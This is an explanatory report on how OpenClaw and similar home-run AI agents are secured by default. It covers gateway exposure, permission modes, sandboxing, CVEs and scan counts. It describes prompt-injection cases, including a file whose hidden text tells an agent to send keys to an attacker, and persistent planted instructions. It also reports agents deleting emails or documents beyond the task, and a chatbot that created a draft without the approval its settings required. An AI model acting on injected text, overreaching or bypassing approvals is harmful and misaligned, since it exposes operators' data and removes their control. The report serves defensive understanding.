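# Security Defaults for People Who Run Autonomous AI Agents at Home

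## What does someone take on by running an AI agent at home?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's files, accounts and programs, often without step-by-step instruction. It sends the email, moves the file or runs the command itself, whereas a chatbot only answers in text and leaves the user to act. Several large companies sell agents as hosted services, but since early 2026 many people have installed one on their own computer. The operator of such an agent, meaning the person who installs and runs it, often has no security training.

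The best-known program of this kind is OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what OpenClaw users write on Reddit, reports that the program had more than 370,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by August 2026. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than installations. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw "is most useful when it has complete access to your digital life", so an operator who restricts the agent gives up part of what they installed it for.

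The Pruitts are a fictional family, and none of them has ever worked in IT. Nora Pruitt runs the front desk of a dental practice. The family keeps a small computer on a shelf in the hall and never switches it off. It already held family photographs and some scanned tax returns when Nora installed the AI agent OpenClaw on it. Running the agent on an always-on computer is common. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes many users installing it on Mac minis that they leave on around the clock. Nora connected the agent to the family's email account and to the messaging app Telegram, and bought one key from a company that sells access to an AI model. She wanted the agent to watch the inbox for emails from the children's school and send a Telegram message when something important came in, a use that OpenClaw's developers suggest in their announcement of version 2.0.

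### From the phone to the calendar

Nora messages the agent on Telegram from work to ask when the money for the school trip is due and to have the date added to the calendar. Telegram is one of the agent's channels, the messaging services through which it receives and answers requests. Her message arrives at the gateway, a program that runs all the time on the computer in the hall and connects the channels, the model and the tools. In OpenClaw, one gateway process handles every channel. The gateway opens the connection to Telegram from inside the house, so Nora did not have to make the home network reachable from outside.

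Anyone who finds a Telegram bot's name can message it, so the gateway first uses pairing to check whether the sender may give orders. The agent does not act on a message from an unknown account until Nora approves the account. A new phone or laptop that tries to control the agent directly also needs approval.

Those controlling devices connect to the gateway at a network address, not through Telegram. OpenClaw's documented default is 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. A program that listens only on that address has a loopback bind, which means it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Even a laptop in the next room cannot reach it. According to OpenClaw's *Network* page, any wider setting requires a working login. If people on the public internet can reach the gateway, the agent is an exposed instance, even if they need a password to log in.

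Once the gateway has accepted Nora's message, the agent's software assembles a text for the model. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software combines the new message with stored material from earlier conversations and a list of the available tools. The software then sends the whole text to the model company's servers, and the company bills the account linked to Nora's key.

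The model has no means of opening a mailbox. It can only return text, and this time the text is a request to run a tool, namely a search of the mail for the word "trip". The software in the hall carries out the search with stored credentials. The access token for the mail account sits on the computer's disk, near the Telegram token and the model key. Without such things the agent would be of little use; *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026)

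An AI agent run at home can require model keys, account credentials, local files and third-party plugins. When the agent searches Nora's mail, it sends the results back to the model as more text, and the model returns a request for the next tool. This loop can run many times before Nora sees anything.

The agent needs a skill to write to the calendar. A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that gives the agent instructions or code for a new task. In OpenClaw, a skill is built around a text file of instructions and may include scripts. A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, so a calendar script inside one could not open the tax returns. An approval prompt pauses the run until Nora allows or denies that one action. Without either protection, the tool acts with all the rights of the user account that the agent runs under. Once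 the agent has added the date to the calendar, it replies over Telegram. The conversation stays on disk, where it can affect later runs.

Some runs start without any message. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes OpenClaw as a set of prompts, a connector to tools and accounts, and a timer that lets the agent act on its own schedule. In the posts that Ma and colleagues read, one operator had been paying for 48 timed checks a day just to learn whether anything was due.

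### Four routes to harm

Harm can come to the Pruitts in four ways: strangers can reach the gateway, hostile content can steer the agent, a skill can be malicious, or the agent can make a mistake on its own.

Strangers can't connect directly to a gateway with a loopback bind unless something exposes it. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, lists the usual causes as a mistake in configuring Docker (a tool that packages a program with everything it needs), installation on a rented cloud server, and the operator's own choice. Nora might make that choice if she wants to open the agent's control page from work and follows a forum post on router settings. OpenClaw's documentation recommends a private network or an encrypted tunnel instead, but she would have to know that these exist. A stranger who gets in can ask the agent to do anything it is able to do. A loopback bind also doesn't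 block programs on the same machine, including the web browser. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the firm Oasis Security that a malicious web page could hijack a locally installed agent during ordinary browsing.

Hostile content can reach an agent without a connection to the gateway. For example, anyone can write to the mailbox that the Pruitts' agent reads. Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise a page in which hidden text orders it to disclose what it knows. Such an attack can work because the model receives Nora's request and the page's contents as one body of text, and nothing reliably marks which part has authority. Pairing does not help, since the request really did come from Nora.

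A hostile message can keep affecting an agent after the agent has processed it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which multi-step attacks planted lasting instructions in the agent's working files. These attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time against models that had resisted a single hostile message.

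An operator who installs a malicious skill brings the hostile instructions in. Anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill collection, and the agent can add skills to itself, as *VeriGrey* (2026) points out. Nora cannot judge a skill by reading its code, and automatic scanners are of limited help. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis by Koc and colleagues of 67,453 submissions to ClawHub. Of the skills that at least one of three scanners flagged as malicious, only one scanner flagged over 80%, and all three flagged 0.69%. The scanners disagree partly because they are designed to look for different things, but a clean result from one scanner is still weak evidence that a skill is safe.

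The last route involves no attacker. Nora asks the agent to tidy the inbox, and it deletes the school's emails along with the advertising. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond the task. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions Chinese users who reported agents deleting documents or disobeying orders. In a safety audit of Clawdbot by Chen and colleagues (also summarised by Zheng and colleagues), the agent passed 58.9% of the tests overall but scored zero on those about misread intentions and unsafe assumptions. Secrets can also leak without an attacker. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) uses dummy passwords to reconstruct a case from a Reddit report. The user asks for help with a faulty project, the agent searches the configuration files for the cause, and the keys in those files end up in the model's input or reply. The reconstruction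 shows that such a leak is plausible, but not how often it happens.

Each protection covers only part of this. Binding to loopback does not protect against a hostile email. A sandbox can keep a bad skill away from the tax returns, but if the agent holds a token for the mail account, the skill can still reach the mail, including password-reset links from other services.

### An administrator without a department

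A company running such an agent would normally have someone to check the configuration before launch, a separate machine to run it on, and a help desk to call if it breaks. Nora has none of these, so if she exposes the gateway to the internet by mistake, no colleague will notice.

Zheng and colleagues describe three barriers for a non-technical operator, who may not see the risk, may see it but not know the remedy, or may know the remedy but be unable to carry it out. In a company, different people spot risks, choose remedies and apply them, so one person's ignorance need not prevent a fix, but at home any one of these barriers leaves the setup unchanged.

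When one person installs, uses and repairs an agent, the three jobs are also hard to keep separate. One user in the Reddit posts, whose Mac mini kept showing permission prompts, wrote, "I feel like I haven't set things up correctly." The prompts may have been working as intended, but to this person they seemed like a fault. Another user kept breaking a working agent almost daily, and blamed this on treating configuration changes "like scratch work". Ma and colleagues also found that operators decided what the agent could access when they installed it, and that some then kept adding to that access. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent.

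Running an agent at home also affects the rest of the family. OpenClaw's security documentation assumes one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a group whose members trust each other, and advises separate gateways and credentials for people who don't. The Pruitts trust each other, but a teenager who can message the agent can, in effect, search Nora's mail, and Nora's husband never agreed to have his tax return on a machine that takes instructions from Telegram.

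### Who the operators are

Nobody seems to have counted how many operators lack technical training. Zheng and colleagues call non-technical users an increasingly large part of the community but give no figure. The closest thing to a census is Du's (2026) survey of 436 OpenClaw users, *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*. Students made up 42.2% of the sample, academics and researchers 21.1%, and industry professionals 36.7%. Of all respondents, 59.2% had a postgraduate degree, and just over half were under 30. Du recruited them through an online survey platform and communities interested in AI tools. The survey did not ask about technical training, and the degree figure does not distinguish computer science from subjects such as history. The three occupational groups account for the whole sample, so no respondents were classed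 as retired.

Retired people run agents, at least in China, where users call it "raising a lobster" after OpenClaw's logo. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 nearly 1,000 people queued outside the headquarters of the technology company Tencent in Shenzhen, where engineers helped students, retirees and office workers install OpenClaw. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) features a 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing. People who had an engineer's help have to make later repairs themselves, though they may not have been able to install the program alone. It is unclear how many kept the agent. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reported that within a month many had concluded that setting up a local agent was often too time-consuming, difficult and expensive for non-technical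 people.

Reddit gives a larger sample but not a better count of people. Ma and colleagues classified 73,093 first-person posts, including some by people with no coding knowledge, but they counted posts, not users, and one user may have written many. Security seems to take up little of the conversation on the forums. Akhond and colleagues started with more than 25,000 posts and kept 162 that described a concrete security concern, though people may worry about things they never post about.

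The blog post *Who is OpenClaw for?* guesses that the typical user is technical enough to install the program but not to manage it. That is one developer's opinion, but it fits the evidence better than either extreme, and for the first half of 2026 the installation process kept some less technical people out. ARY News' *OpenClaw creates a social network for AI agents* quotes a leading maintainer, known as Shadow, telling people who could not run a command line that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous a project for you to use safely". Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, removed much of that barrier by letting newcomers reach a first conversation quickly and finish the setup by talking to the agent. Du's survey and both collections of Reddit posts are older than that release, so the share of operators like Nora is probably higher now than they suggest.

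## Which protections do current agents switch on at installation?

Someone who installs an agent and starts talking to it within a few minutes has made few decisions about security, so the developers' defaults apply until that person changes them. A new OpenClaw installation has fairly strict limits on who can contact the agent but very loose limits on what the agent can do afterwards.

Defaults can change within weeks. OpenClaw published 106 releases over 230 days before version 2.0 (also numbered 2026.8.1). By 10 November 2026, the newest stable version was 2026.11.3, according to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026).

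### Who can reach the agent

On an ordinary installation, the gateway listens only on the loopback interface by default, according to the OpenClaw *Security* page in July 2026. Censys, a company that scans the internet, also described a loopback default, but the security-rating company SecurityScorecard said that the gateway listened on all network interfaces by default.

SecurityScorecard's description is correct for container images but wrong for regular installations. By October 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* page listed loopback as the default for a regular installation and an exposed bind as the default for container images. A container packages a program and isolates it from the rest of the machine. If the gateway listened only on the container's own loopback address, even the computer running the container could not reach it in the usual way, which is a practical reason for the exception.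 OpenClaw's release notes for a May 2026 test version (2026.5.10-beta.5) also describe how the software detects when it is running in a container and chooses the bind accordingly.

The protections Nora Pruitt starts with therefore depend on which installation guide she follows. If she uses a Docker container and publishes its port, her computer's firewall may not protect her, because Docker can route traffic around the firewall's ordinary rules.

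As of July 2026, OpenClaw's gateway also refuses connections unless it has a working login, and setup generates an access token even when the gateway listens only on loopback. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reports that version 2.0 added a setup check that stops a network installation, before anything on the machine changes, if it would expose OpenClaw without a login.

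A device that connects directly from the same computer gets automatic approval, while one elsewhere on the home network normally needs Nora's approval. Version 2.0 loosened this a little. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes, a machine on a private network can get automatic approval by passing an identity check over SSH, a standard method of remote login. That check is on by default, so an operator who wants to approve every machine personally has to turn it off.

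OpenClaw has required pairing for chat messages by default since version 2026.1.8, released in January 2026. In the *clawdbot 2026.1.8* release notes, the project marked the change as a security matter and urged people to update as soon as possible. An unknown sender receives a pairing code that expires after an hour. A few workplace chat channels are exceptions, such as ClickClack, where the agent trusts every workspace member by default.

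In group chats, the agent responds only if the group or sender is on an approved list, and usually only when someone mentions it by name. These limits control who can trigger the agent, but not everything it reads. According to the July 2026 documentation, the agent by default passed quoted messages and earlier conversation to the model even if their senders were not on the list. An approved relative who replies to a stranger's message can therefore expose the model to the stranger's text.

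Whether the agent separates private messages by sender depends on how the operator installed it. The configuration default is one shared conversation for all senders, but the command-line setup normally writes a stricter value that gives each sender their own. If Nora copied a configuration file from a forum and skipped the setup, her messages and her teenager's could end up in the same conversation.

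### What the agent can do with a request

By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the operator's computer without asking for approval. Its documentation described this default in May 2026 and still did in July. The developers call it "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", reasoning that a personal agent should trust its one operator. That reasoning works well enough for the operator's own requests, but it is much weaker when a hostile email alters a request as the model processes it.

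Version 2.0 introduced four permission modes, which an operator can choose for each session. OpenClaw's *permission modes* table, from August 2026, describes them as follows:

- In `read-only` mode the agent can read files in the session's folder and cannot run commands.
- In `guarded` mode it can also write there, and a person must approve any command that is not on a list of allowed commands.
- In `workspace` mode a language model reviews commands and can allow them, deny them or ask a person.
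- In `full` mode the agent has unrestricted access to files and runs commands without review.

A test in September 2026 showed "Full Access" as the default, and OpenClaw's documentation from the same month uses the label "Default (Full Access)". Version 2.0 therefore made the agent easier for operators to restrict but did not change the default. Sessions started before the upgrade also kept their old settings unless someone chose a mode for them.

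OpenClaw does enforce the new modes to some extent. According to its *Policy as code* page, a read-only session leaves out OpenClaw's own editing tools, so the model cannot use them. Only an administrator can select full access, but Nora is the administrator at home, so she can select it herself.

OpenClaw's developers recommend stricter settings than their default. In July 2026 the *Permission modes* page recommended `auto` for coding agents that need access to the host. OpenClaw had described this setting in May as running commands on an approved list at once and sending others to review. The security page also offers a configuration that blocks commands entirely, under the heading "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds". An experienced user may well need only a minute to paste it into the right file, but Nora would first have to learn that the file exists.

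Full access also affects the agent's own settings. In July, the agent could make only a short list of low-risk changes through the documented configuration tool, and could not use it to alter the rules on command approval. By September, the agent could request other lasting changes through a separate tool, and under Default (Full Access) OpenClaw made the permitted ones without asking for approval. Other restrictions, such as a sandbox, still applied if the operator had set them up.

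### Is the sandbox on?

According to one research paper, OpenClaw runs commands in a sandbox by default when one is available, starting with versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1. But reports on version 2.0, including TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026), describe the sandbox as off by default.

The disagreement comes from two separate settings. One turns the sandbox on, and the other chooses where a command runs. The second defaults to `auto`, which runs a command in the sandbox if the operator has turned the sandbox on, and directly on the computer otherwise. OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation states that sandboxing is opt-in. Its May documentation warned against assuming that unconfigured commands still ran in a sandbox.

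The documentation shipped with OpenClaw version 2026.6.9 also describes the sandbox as optional, with tools running on the host when it is off. The README from 30 August 2026, the day of the 2.0 release, gives the same default for the main session. On a fresh installation, therefore, the operator has not yet met the condition "if a sandbox is available."

Turning on the sandbox takes some work because it uses Docker unless the operator chooses another system. By default, tools inside the sandbox get a separate working folder and cannot see the agent's usual one. The developers do not claim it is a perfect barrier.

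Nora could instead run the whole gateway in a container, which would keep the agent away from her tax returns as long as she didn't share that folder with it. But the container image's gateway accepts connections from beyond loopback by default. Neither of the two standard ways of installing OpenClaw both confines the agent and limits the gateway to loopback without further configuration.

Some narrower limits are on from the start. The agent uses its own browser profile, so it doesn't automatically share Nora's website logins, and the browser tool blocks addresses on the private network. One of the file-editing tools can change files only in the agent's workspace, but this limit achieves little on a default installation because a shell command can change files outside it.

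### Secrets, skills and updates

OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation lists files for the WhatsApp login and the model accounts in a folder under the user's home directory. The Telegram token can be stored in the main configuration or in its own file. On a default installation, the agent's shell commands can read these files.

Version 2.0 allowed protected credentials to reach supported services without appearing in the text the model receives. Version 2026.11.3 removed some further leaks, for example by hiding certain credentials when the agent reads its configuration. These changes make it less likely that a key ends up in a reply by accident, but they don't stop a command from opening a file.

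As of July 2026, OpenClaw has no built-in check that blocks dangerous code when someone installs or updates a plugin, an extension that runs inside the gateway. Operators can set an installation policy for plugins and skills, including skills from ClawHub, but they must supply the program that decides whether to allow each installation. Version 2.0 rechecks details such as a plugin's publisher and version during installation, which protects more against a swapped package than against a malicious publisher.

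According to the September 2026 documentation, the agent updates OpenClaw only when the user explicitly asks. This prevents a hostile message from changing the installed version without the operator's involvement, but operators who rely on the agent for maintenance have to remember to request updates.

### How well the defaults resist attack

With prompts and the sandbox both off, much depends on whether the model refuses a harmful instruction. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested this with 47 attack scenarios of up to three conversation turns each. They ran OpenClaw's main development branch (they give no version number) on a Mac and connected it to six models in turn. Without any added defence, OpenClaw blocked 83.0% of attacks with Claude Opus 4.6, 68.1% with Qwen3 Max, 48.9% with GPT 5.3 Codex, 27.7% with Kimi K2.5, 23.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro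 and 17.0% with DeepSeek V3.2.

The agent software was the same each time, so most of the difference presumably comes from the models. Because providers change their models often, these percentages are a poor guide to a model someone chooses in December 2026. The spread is more informative, because it shows that two people with identical OpenClaw settings could have had very different protection.

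The study's best-known figure, a 17% defence rate averaged across the six models, covers only the scenarios in which the agent tried to leave its folder. The overall rates in the study average about 45%. Jin and colleagues cite a "17% native defense rate" for OpenClaw and credit it to a different paper, by Ying and colleagues. If this is the same number, they have omitted that it applies only to those scenarios.

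Only three of the scenarios tested sandbox escape. In one, the agent read a system file by moving up through the folders. In another it opened a system log directly, and in the third it created a link to a file outside its folder. Shan and colleagues logged shell commands that left the folder during the baseline tests but did not block them, so the result shows that models rarely refuse to open files elsewhere on the machine, and opening such files is often reasonable. The result doesn't measure how well OpenClaw's Docker sandbox contains an agent when turned on, but it does apply to a fresh installation, which doesn't block such commands either.

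In another scenario, closer to the Pruitts' inbox, the researchers asked the agent to summarise a file. The file contained hidden instructions to send the machine's environment variables, which can include keys, to an attacker. The agent refused to follow them when it ran on Claude or Qwen, and followed them when it ran on Kimi, Gemini or DeepSeek. Its behaviour varied on GPT. A single scenario shows that the attack can work, but gives only a rough idea of which models resist it.

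Shan and colleagues then added a defence layer that screened the agent's actions and required approval for risky ones. The defence rate rose to 91.5% with Claude and 65.9% with GPT, but each of the other four models gained only one or two scenarios. The layer missed many attacks because it matched actions against known patterns and checked each action separately, and a longer list of patterns would not have raised DeepSeek's defence rate to Claude's.

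*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports results from 205 attack tests. With GPT-5.4 mini as the model, 16 of 29 attempts to gather information about the machine succeeded, including attempts to find files containing credentials. Attempts to evade detection succeeded in 4 of 28 cases with GPT-5.4 mini and 6 of 28 with Kimi K2.5. No attack on the extension system succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini. The paper cites this as a sign of fairly complete protection in OpenClaw, but the model itself may have refused many of the attacks, and the documentation describes little that would block a malicious plugin at installation.

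The audit of Clawdbot by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Jin and colleagues report that the agent passed 57% of the audit's prompt-injection tests. The whole audit had 34 cases across six kinds of risk, so a few different outcomes would have changed that percentage a lot.

OpenClaw's developers advise using the newest and strongest models for any agent with tools, and warn against using older or smaller ones to read untrusted content. But the setup in version 2.0 starts from whatever AI access is already on the computer, including qualifying models that run locally. According to Pogorelec, it then checks that the chosen model can answer a request. This check doesn't show whether the model would obey malicious instructions in an email.

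### Other agents ask more often

Most comparable agents start with more restrictions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts in a mode that runs only read-only operations without asking, according to Arantic's *Permissions*, a third-party guide. Anthropic's *permission modes* page states that a settings file in a project folder cannot switch on the more autonomous `auto` mode, so a downloaded project cannot loosen the agent's restrictions that way.

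Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents around the start of June 2026, and their paper, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, is the best evidence on three other products. The agents ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini. Two open alternatives, ZeroClaw and Docker Agent, have their own documentation describing their defaults. ZeroClaw takes messages from chat channels, as OpenClaw does, and its defaults are on the page *The security model*.

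| Agent | Behaviour before the user changes anything | What the user can change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Runs commands on the computer without asking | Four modes, from read-only to full access | OpenClaw, July 2026; OpenClaw, August 2026 |
| Claude Code | Runs read-only operations and asks about the rest | Other modes allow file edits, or nearly everything with background checks | Arantic, undated |
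| Claude Cowork | Asks often, for example about access to a folder | Can grant folder access, but cannot withdraw it within that session | Michael and Roesner, May–June 2026 |
| Codex | Asks the user to approve actions | Can turn on an AI reviewer for all tools in the session | Michael and Roesner, May–June 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Acts freely in a remote browser | No permission settings found for that browser | Michael and Roesner, May–June 2026 |
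| ZeroClaw | Runs low-risk actions, asks about medium-risk ones and blocks high-risk ones | Can choose read-only or full autonomy | ZeroClaw, undated |
| Docker Agent | Runs read-only tools and asks about everything else | Several safety modes, including one that runs nearly everything | Docker, undated |

OpenClaw has an understandable reason to differ from the coding agents. Someone using Claude Code in a terminal is usually at the keyboard and can answer a prompt, but Nora is at the dental practice while her agent works, and an unanswered prompt would leave the school's email unread. That reason is weaker since version 2.0, because an operator can now answer approval requests from a phone and approve a recurring task once instead of every time it runs. ZeroClaw also shows that a chat-based agent can start with limits on its commands, although its documentation doesn't show how many people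 keep them.

An agent that asks for approval by default may still ask less often than its settings suggest. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval" for a tool, but Claude created an email draft without asking them. A technical log showed that no approval was required. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or block it, so they had no way to make Claude ask first. A draft is harmless, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked before Claude created one.

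ChatGPT's protections depended on how the agent reached the user's account. In ordinary chat, it required approval for every action that had a permission setting, but in agent mode it did some of the same things through a remote browser without asking, including opening Gmail.

Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions, mostly from research papers. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. None fully achieved all three. Twelve tried to reduce the user's work, and five of those predicted the permissions from the request or its context. Such a system could suit Nora, who wants to ask about a school trip without first deciding which folders and commands the agent needs. But a prediction can be wrong, and only six of the proposals clearly let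 a user change or withdraw a permission later.

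## What has gone wrong with agents that people run themselves?

People who run their own agents have lost email to an agent's mistake, and attackers have given them skills that steal passwords. The most often quoted evidence, however, is that anyone on the internet can reach tens of thousands of OpenClaw gateways. Those counts are real, but they are weak evidence of harm and even weaker evidence about homes. Most of the evidence comes from the first months of 2026, and nearly all of it concerns OpenClaw.

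### Counting exposed gateways

Scanning companies usually recognise an agent by its control page, the web page an operator uses to manage the gateway. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a rise from around 1,000 visible instances to over 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January 2026. The security company Hunt.io published its own count in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026). Cruz, of the security-rating company Bitsight, reported on daily scans in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covers SecurityScorecard's figures, and Sabin (2026) covers a newer Censys count in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*.

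| Date | Scanning company | What it counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | Censys | Control pages with either of two titles, on one day | 21,639 | Censys |
| Published 3 February 2026 | Hunt.io | Control pages with any of three titles | 17,470 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* |
| 27 January to 8 February 2026 | Bitsight | Distinct instances on the default port, added up over daily scans | Over 30,000 | Cruz |
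| February 2026 | SecurityScorecard | Exposed instances | 40,214 on 28,663 addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Published 13 October 2026 | Censys | Exposed control panels | Over 54,000 | Sabin |

The companies counted different things. Bitsight added up every instance it saw over 13 days, so its total includes even agents that people tried for one afternoon. It also looked only at the port (a numbered entrance on a network address) that OpenClaw uses by default, where Hunt.io found just 47.3% of the instances it counted. Censys searched in January for pages titled with the program's two older names, so it missed pages with the new name, which made up 8.8% of Hunt.io's results a few days later. SecurityScorecard's total would have been more than a quarter lower if it had counted addresses instead of instances. Its public dashboard also updates every 15 minutes, so people who quote it at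 different times get different numbers.

The October total is about two and a half times the January total. The number of installations also grew, but nobody knows by how much, so the share of agents exposed could have risen or fallen.

Censys found that most of the instances it could reach still asked for a token, so strangers who can reach a panel can't necessarily use it. A token gives some protection, but Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a password or token, which an attacker could guess at once. The only breakdown by type of login comes second-hand from HackingPassion, which reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found over 1,800 panels in a January check. Eight had no login, 47 had a working one, and the rest fell somewhere in between, so the number of truly open panels is very uncertain.

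SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run commands on the machine. It also called 63% of deployments vulnerable. The 12,812 instances are only 32% of 40,214, so the 63% figure must rest on a broader definition or a different total. Sabin notes that Censys's October data do not show whether the panels are exploitable.

### Few of the exposed agents are in homes

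Hunt.io looked up who runs the networks behind 2,500 of the addresses it found. Hosting companies ran the networks for 98.6% of these addresses. Only 20 addresses belonged to ordinary internet providers, and 16 were on business connections. If Nora Pruitt had exposed the computer in the hall, its address would have been in the internet provider group.

Part of the explanation is technical. A home router normally has one public address for the whole household and drops outside connections unless someone has configured it to forward them. A scan of the Pruitts' address therefore reaches the router but reveals nothing about the agent behind it. Scanners also miss agents that their operators reach through a tunnel, and Censys knew of no reliable figure for how many people use one.

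Still, scanners can detect devices on household-type connections when someone has exposed them to the internet. In Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), about 70% of roughly 134,000 exposed industrial control hosts were on consumer and mobile networks. The comparison is rough, since a pump with its own mobile connection differs from a computer behind a family router. But it suggests that home addresses are rare in the agent counts partly because few people at home open the gateway to the internet, and not only because scanners cannot detect them.

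Amateurs may still be running the rented servers. Cruz mentions people who rent a server for five dollars to try OpenClaw, and online influencers who recommend doing so. Someone with Nora's skills who follows that advice gets a machine with a public address from the start and no router in front of it. These rentals also make the industry breakdowns hard to use. SecurityScorecard named information services as the most affected industry, but Cruz points out that the technology sector includes the hosting companies whose servers private users rent.

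So the counts are decent evidence about agents on rented servers, but we can't use them to work out what fraction of home agents are exposed, because nobody knows how many home agents there are.

### Two flaws that got past a loopback bind

Two flaws from January 2026 are more instructive for people at home than the counts, because attackers could exploit either one even if the gateway was bound to loopback.

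The first involved a reverse proxy, a program that accepts outside connections and passes them to another program on the same machine. Some operators set one up so that they could reach a gateway that listened only on loopback. The gateway trusted every connection from its own machine as the owner's. Connections through the proxy also came from that machine, so the gateway treated strangers on the internet as the owner.

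*Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) traces the repair through OpenClaw's code history. On 26 January the developers changed the gateway to check for the marks a proxy leaves on forwarded connections. If it finds them, it no longer treats the visitor as local unless the operator has listed that proxy as trusted. The same day they closed a related gap that had let anyone into a gateway with no password or token in its settings.

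A researcher got into real agents before the repair. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, reports that the researcher took credentials for connected applications from exposed configuration files and got an agent to run commands with full administrator rights inside its container. HackingPassion's account of O'Reilly's findings lists model keys, Telegram tokens and months of private conversations. These findings confirm that real people's data was exposed, although the person who found the proxy flaw reported it to the developers and there is no sign of misuse.

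Fogel and Cohen put a decoy gateway on the internet, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Visitors asked for the configuration, the conversation history and the list of connected machines. One address produced 67% of the traffic. Some of the commands did not exist in OpenClaw and were probably meant for another program, so this was partly general-purpose scanning. Some visitors tried to use outdated versions of the connection protocol, and Fogel and Cohen infer from this that attackers were finding unpatched gateways. The decoy can't show that, because it recorded only what visitors tried on it and not whether the same attempts worked elsewhere.

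The second flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-25253. Sources disagree about what it was, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is the best guide. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), versions of OpenClaw before 2026.1.29 took a gateway address from a web link, connected to that address without asking the user, and sent it a token. If Nora had clicked on a link prepared by an attacker, say in an email, her browser would have opened the control page, read the attacker's address from the link, and handed over the token that protects her gateway.

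According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an attacker with the token could connect to the gateway, loosen its sandbox and tool settings, and run commands on the computer. Binding the gateway to loopback didn't prevent this, because the victim's own browser made the first connection from the same computer. GitLab lists the severity as 8.8 out of 10.

Hunt.io instead reports that anyone who could reach a gateway could download its stored keys from an unprotected address, which would have endangered only exposed instances. According to the database, the flaw also threatened a home user whose agent was not exposed if the user clicked a malicious link. MITRE and GitLab agree with the database. Hunt.io's headline figure of over 17,500 vulnerable instances is therefore better read as a count of control pages, which is how the company arrived at it.

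No source here documents a victim of this flaw. On 3 February 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA put exploitation at the proof-of-concept stage, according to the vulnerability database GCVE. Researchers had shown that the attack worked, but CISA had not recorded criminals using it. Installing version 2026.1.29 fixes the flaw.

### Advisories and complaints

Researchers and others filed 470 advisories, or notices of security flaws, against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts them by the part of the program affected. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit that ran until 16 February. Another 150 followed by the end of February, while the developers were still fixing the first batch, and 247 more came in March and early April.

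The gateway's connection interface accounted for 121 advisories, including 7 critical and 47 high-severity ones. The chat channels accounted for 119, and the rules that decide which commands may run accounted for 77. Plugins and skills had 28, and the text that the model reads had 11.

Thirteen advisories describe channels that checked senders against the approved list by display name or username, which people can change, instead of by permanent account number. On Telegram, someone else can take a username that a person has given up. If Nora had approved her husband by username and he later changed it, a stranger who claimed the old name could have given the agent orders. The developers fixed this by accepting only the permanent number.

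The total of 470 advisories is high for a program that was a few months old, partly because OpenClaw had become famous within weeks and many researchers went looking for flaws. The advisories record possible harm, not harm that someone suffered. Their distribution also reflects where the code had bugs more than where the danger was greatest. A gateway that skips a check has a bug that someone can report and repair, but a model that obeys a hostile email may have no faulty line of code behind it. The fact that only 11 advisories concern text the model reads is therefore not evidence that the risk of prompt injection is low.

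Akhond and colleagues matched user complaints, drawn from their 162 Reddit posts and 180 security issues on OpenClaw's GitHub page, to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 instances. Access failures were the most common, with 184 instances (35.3%). Exposure of sensitive information made up 18.4%, injection 16.7%, and unsafe execution, which includes bad skills and plugins, 11.7%.

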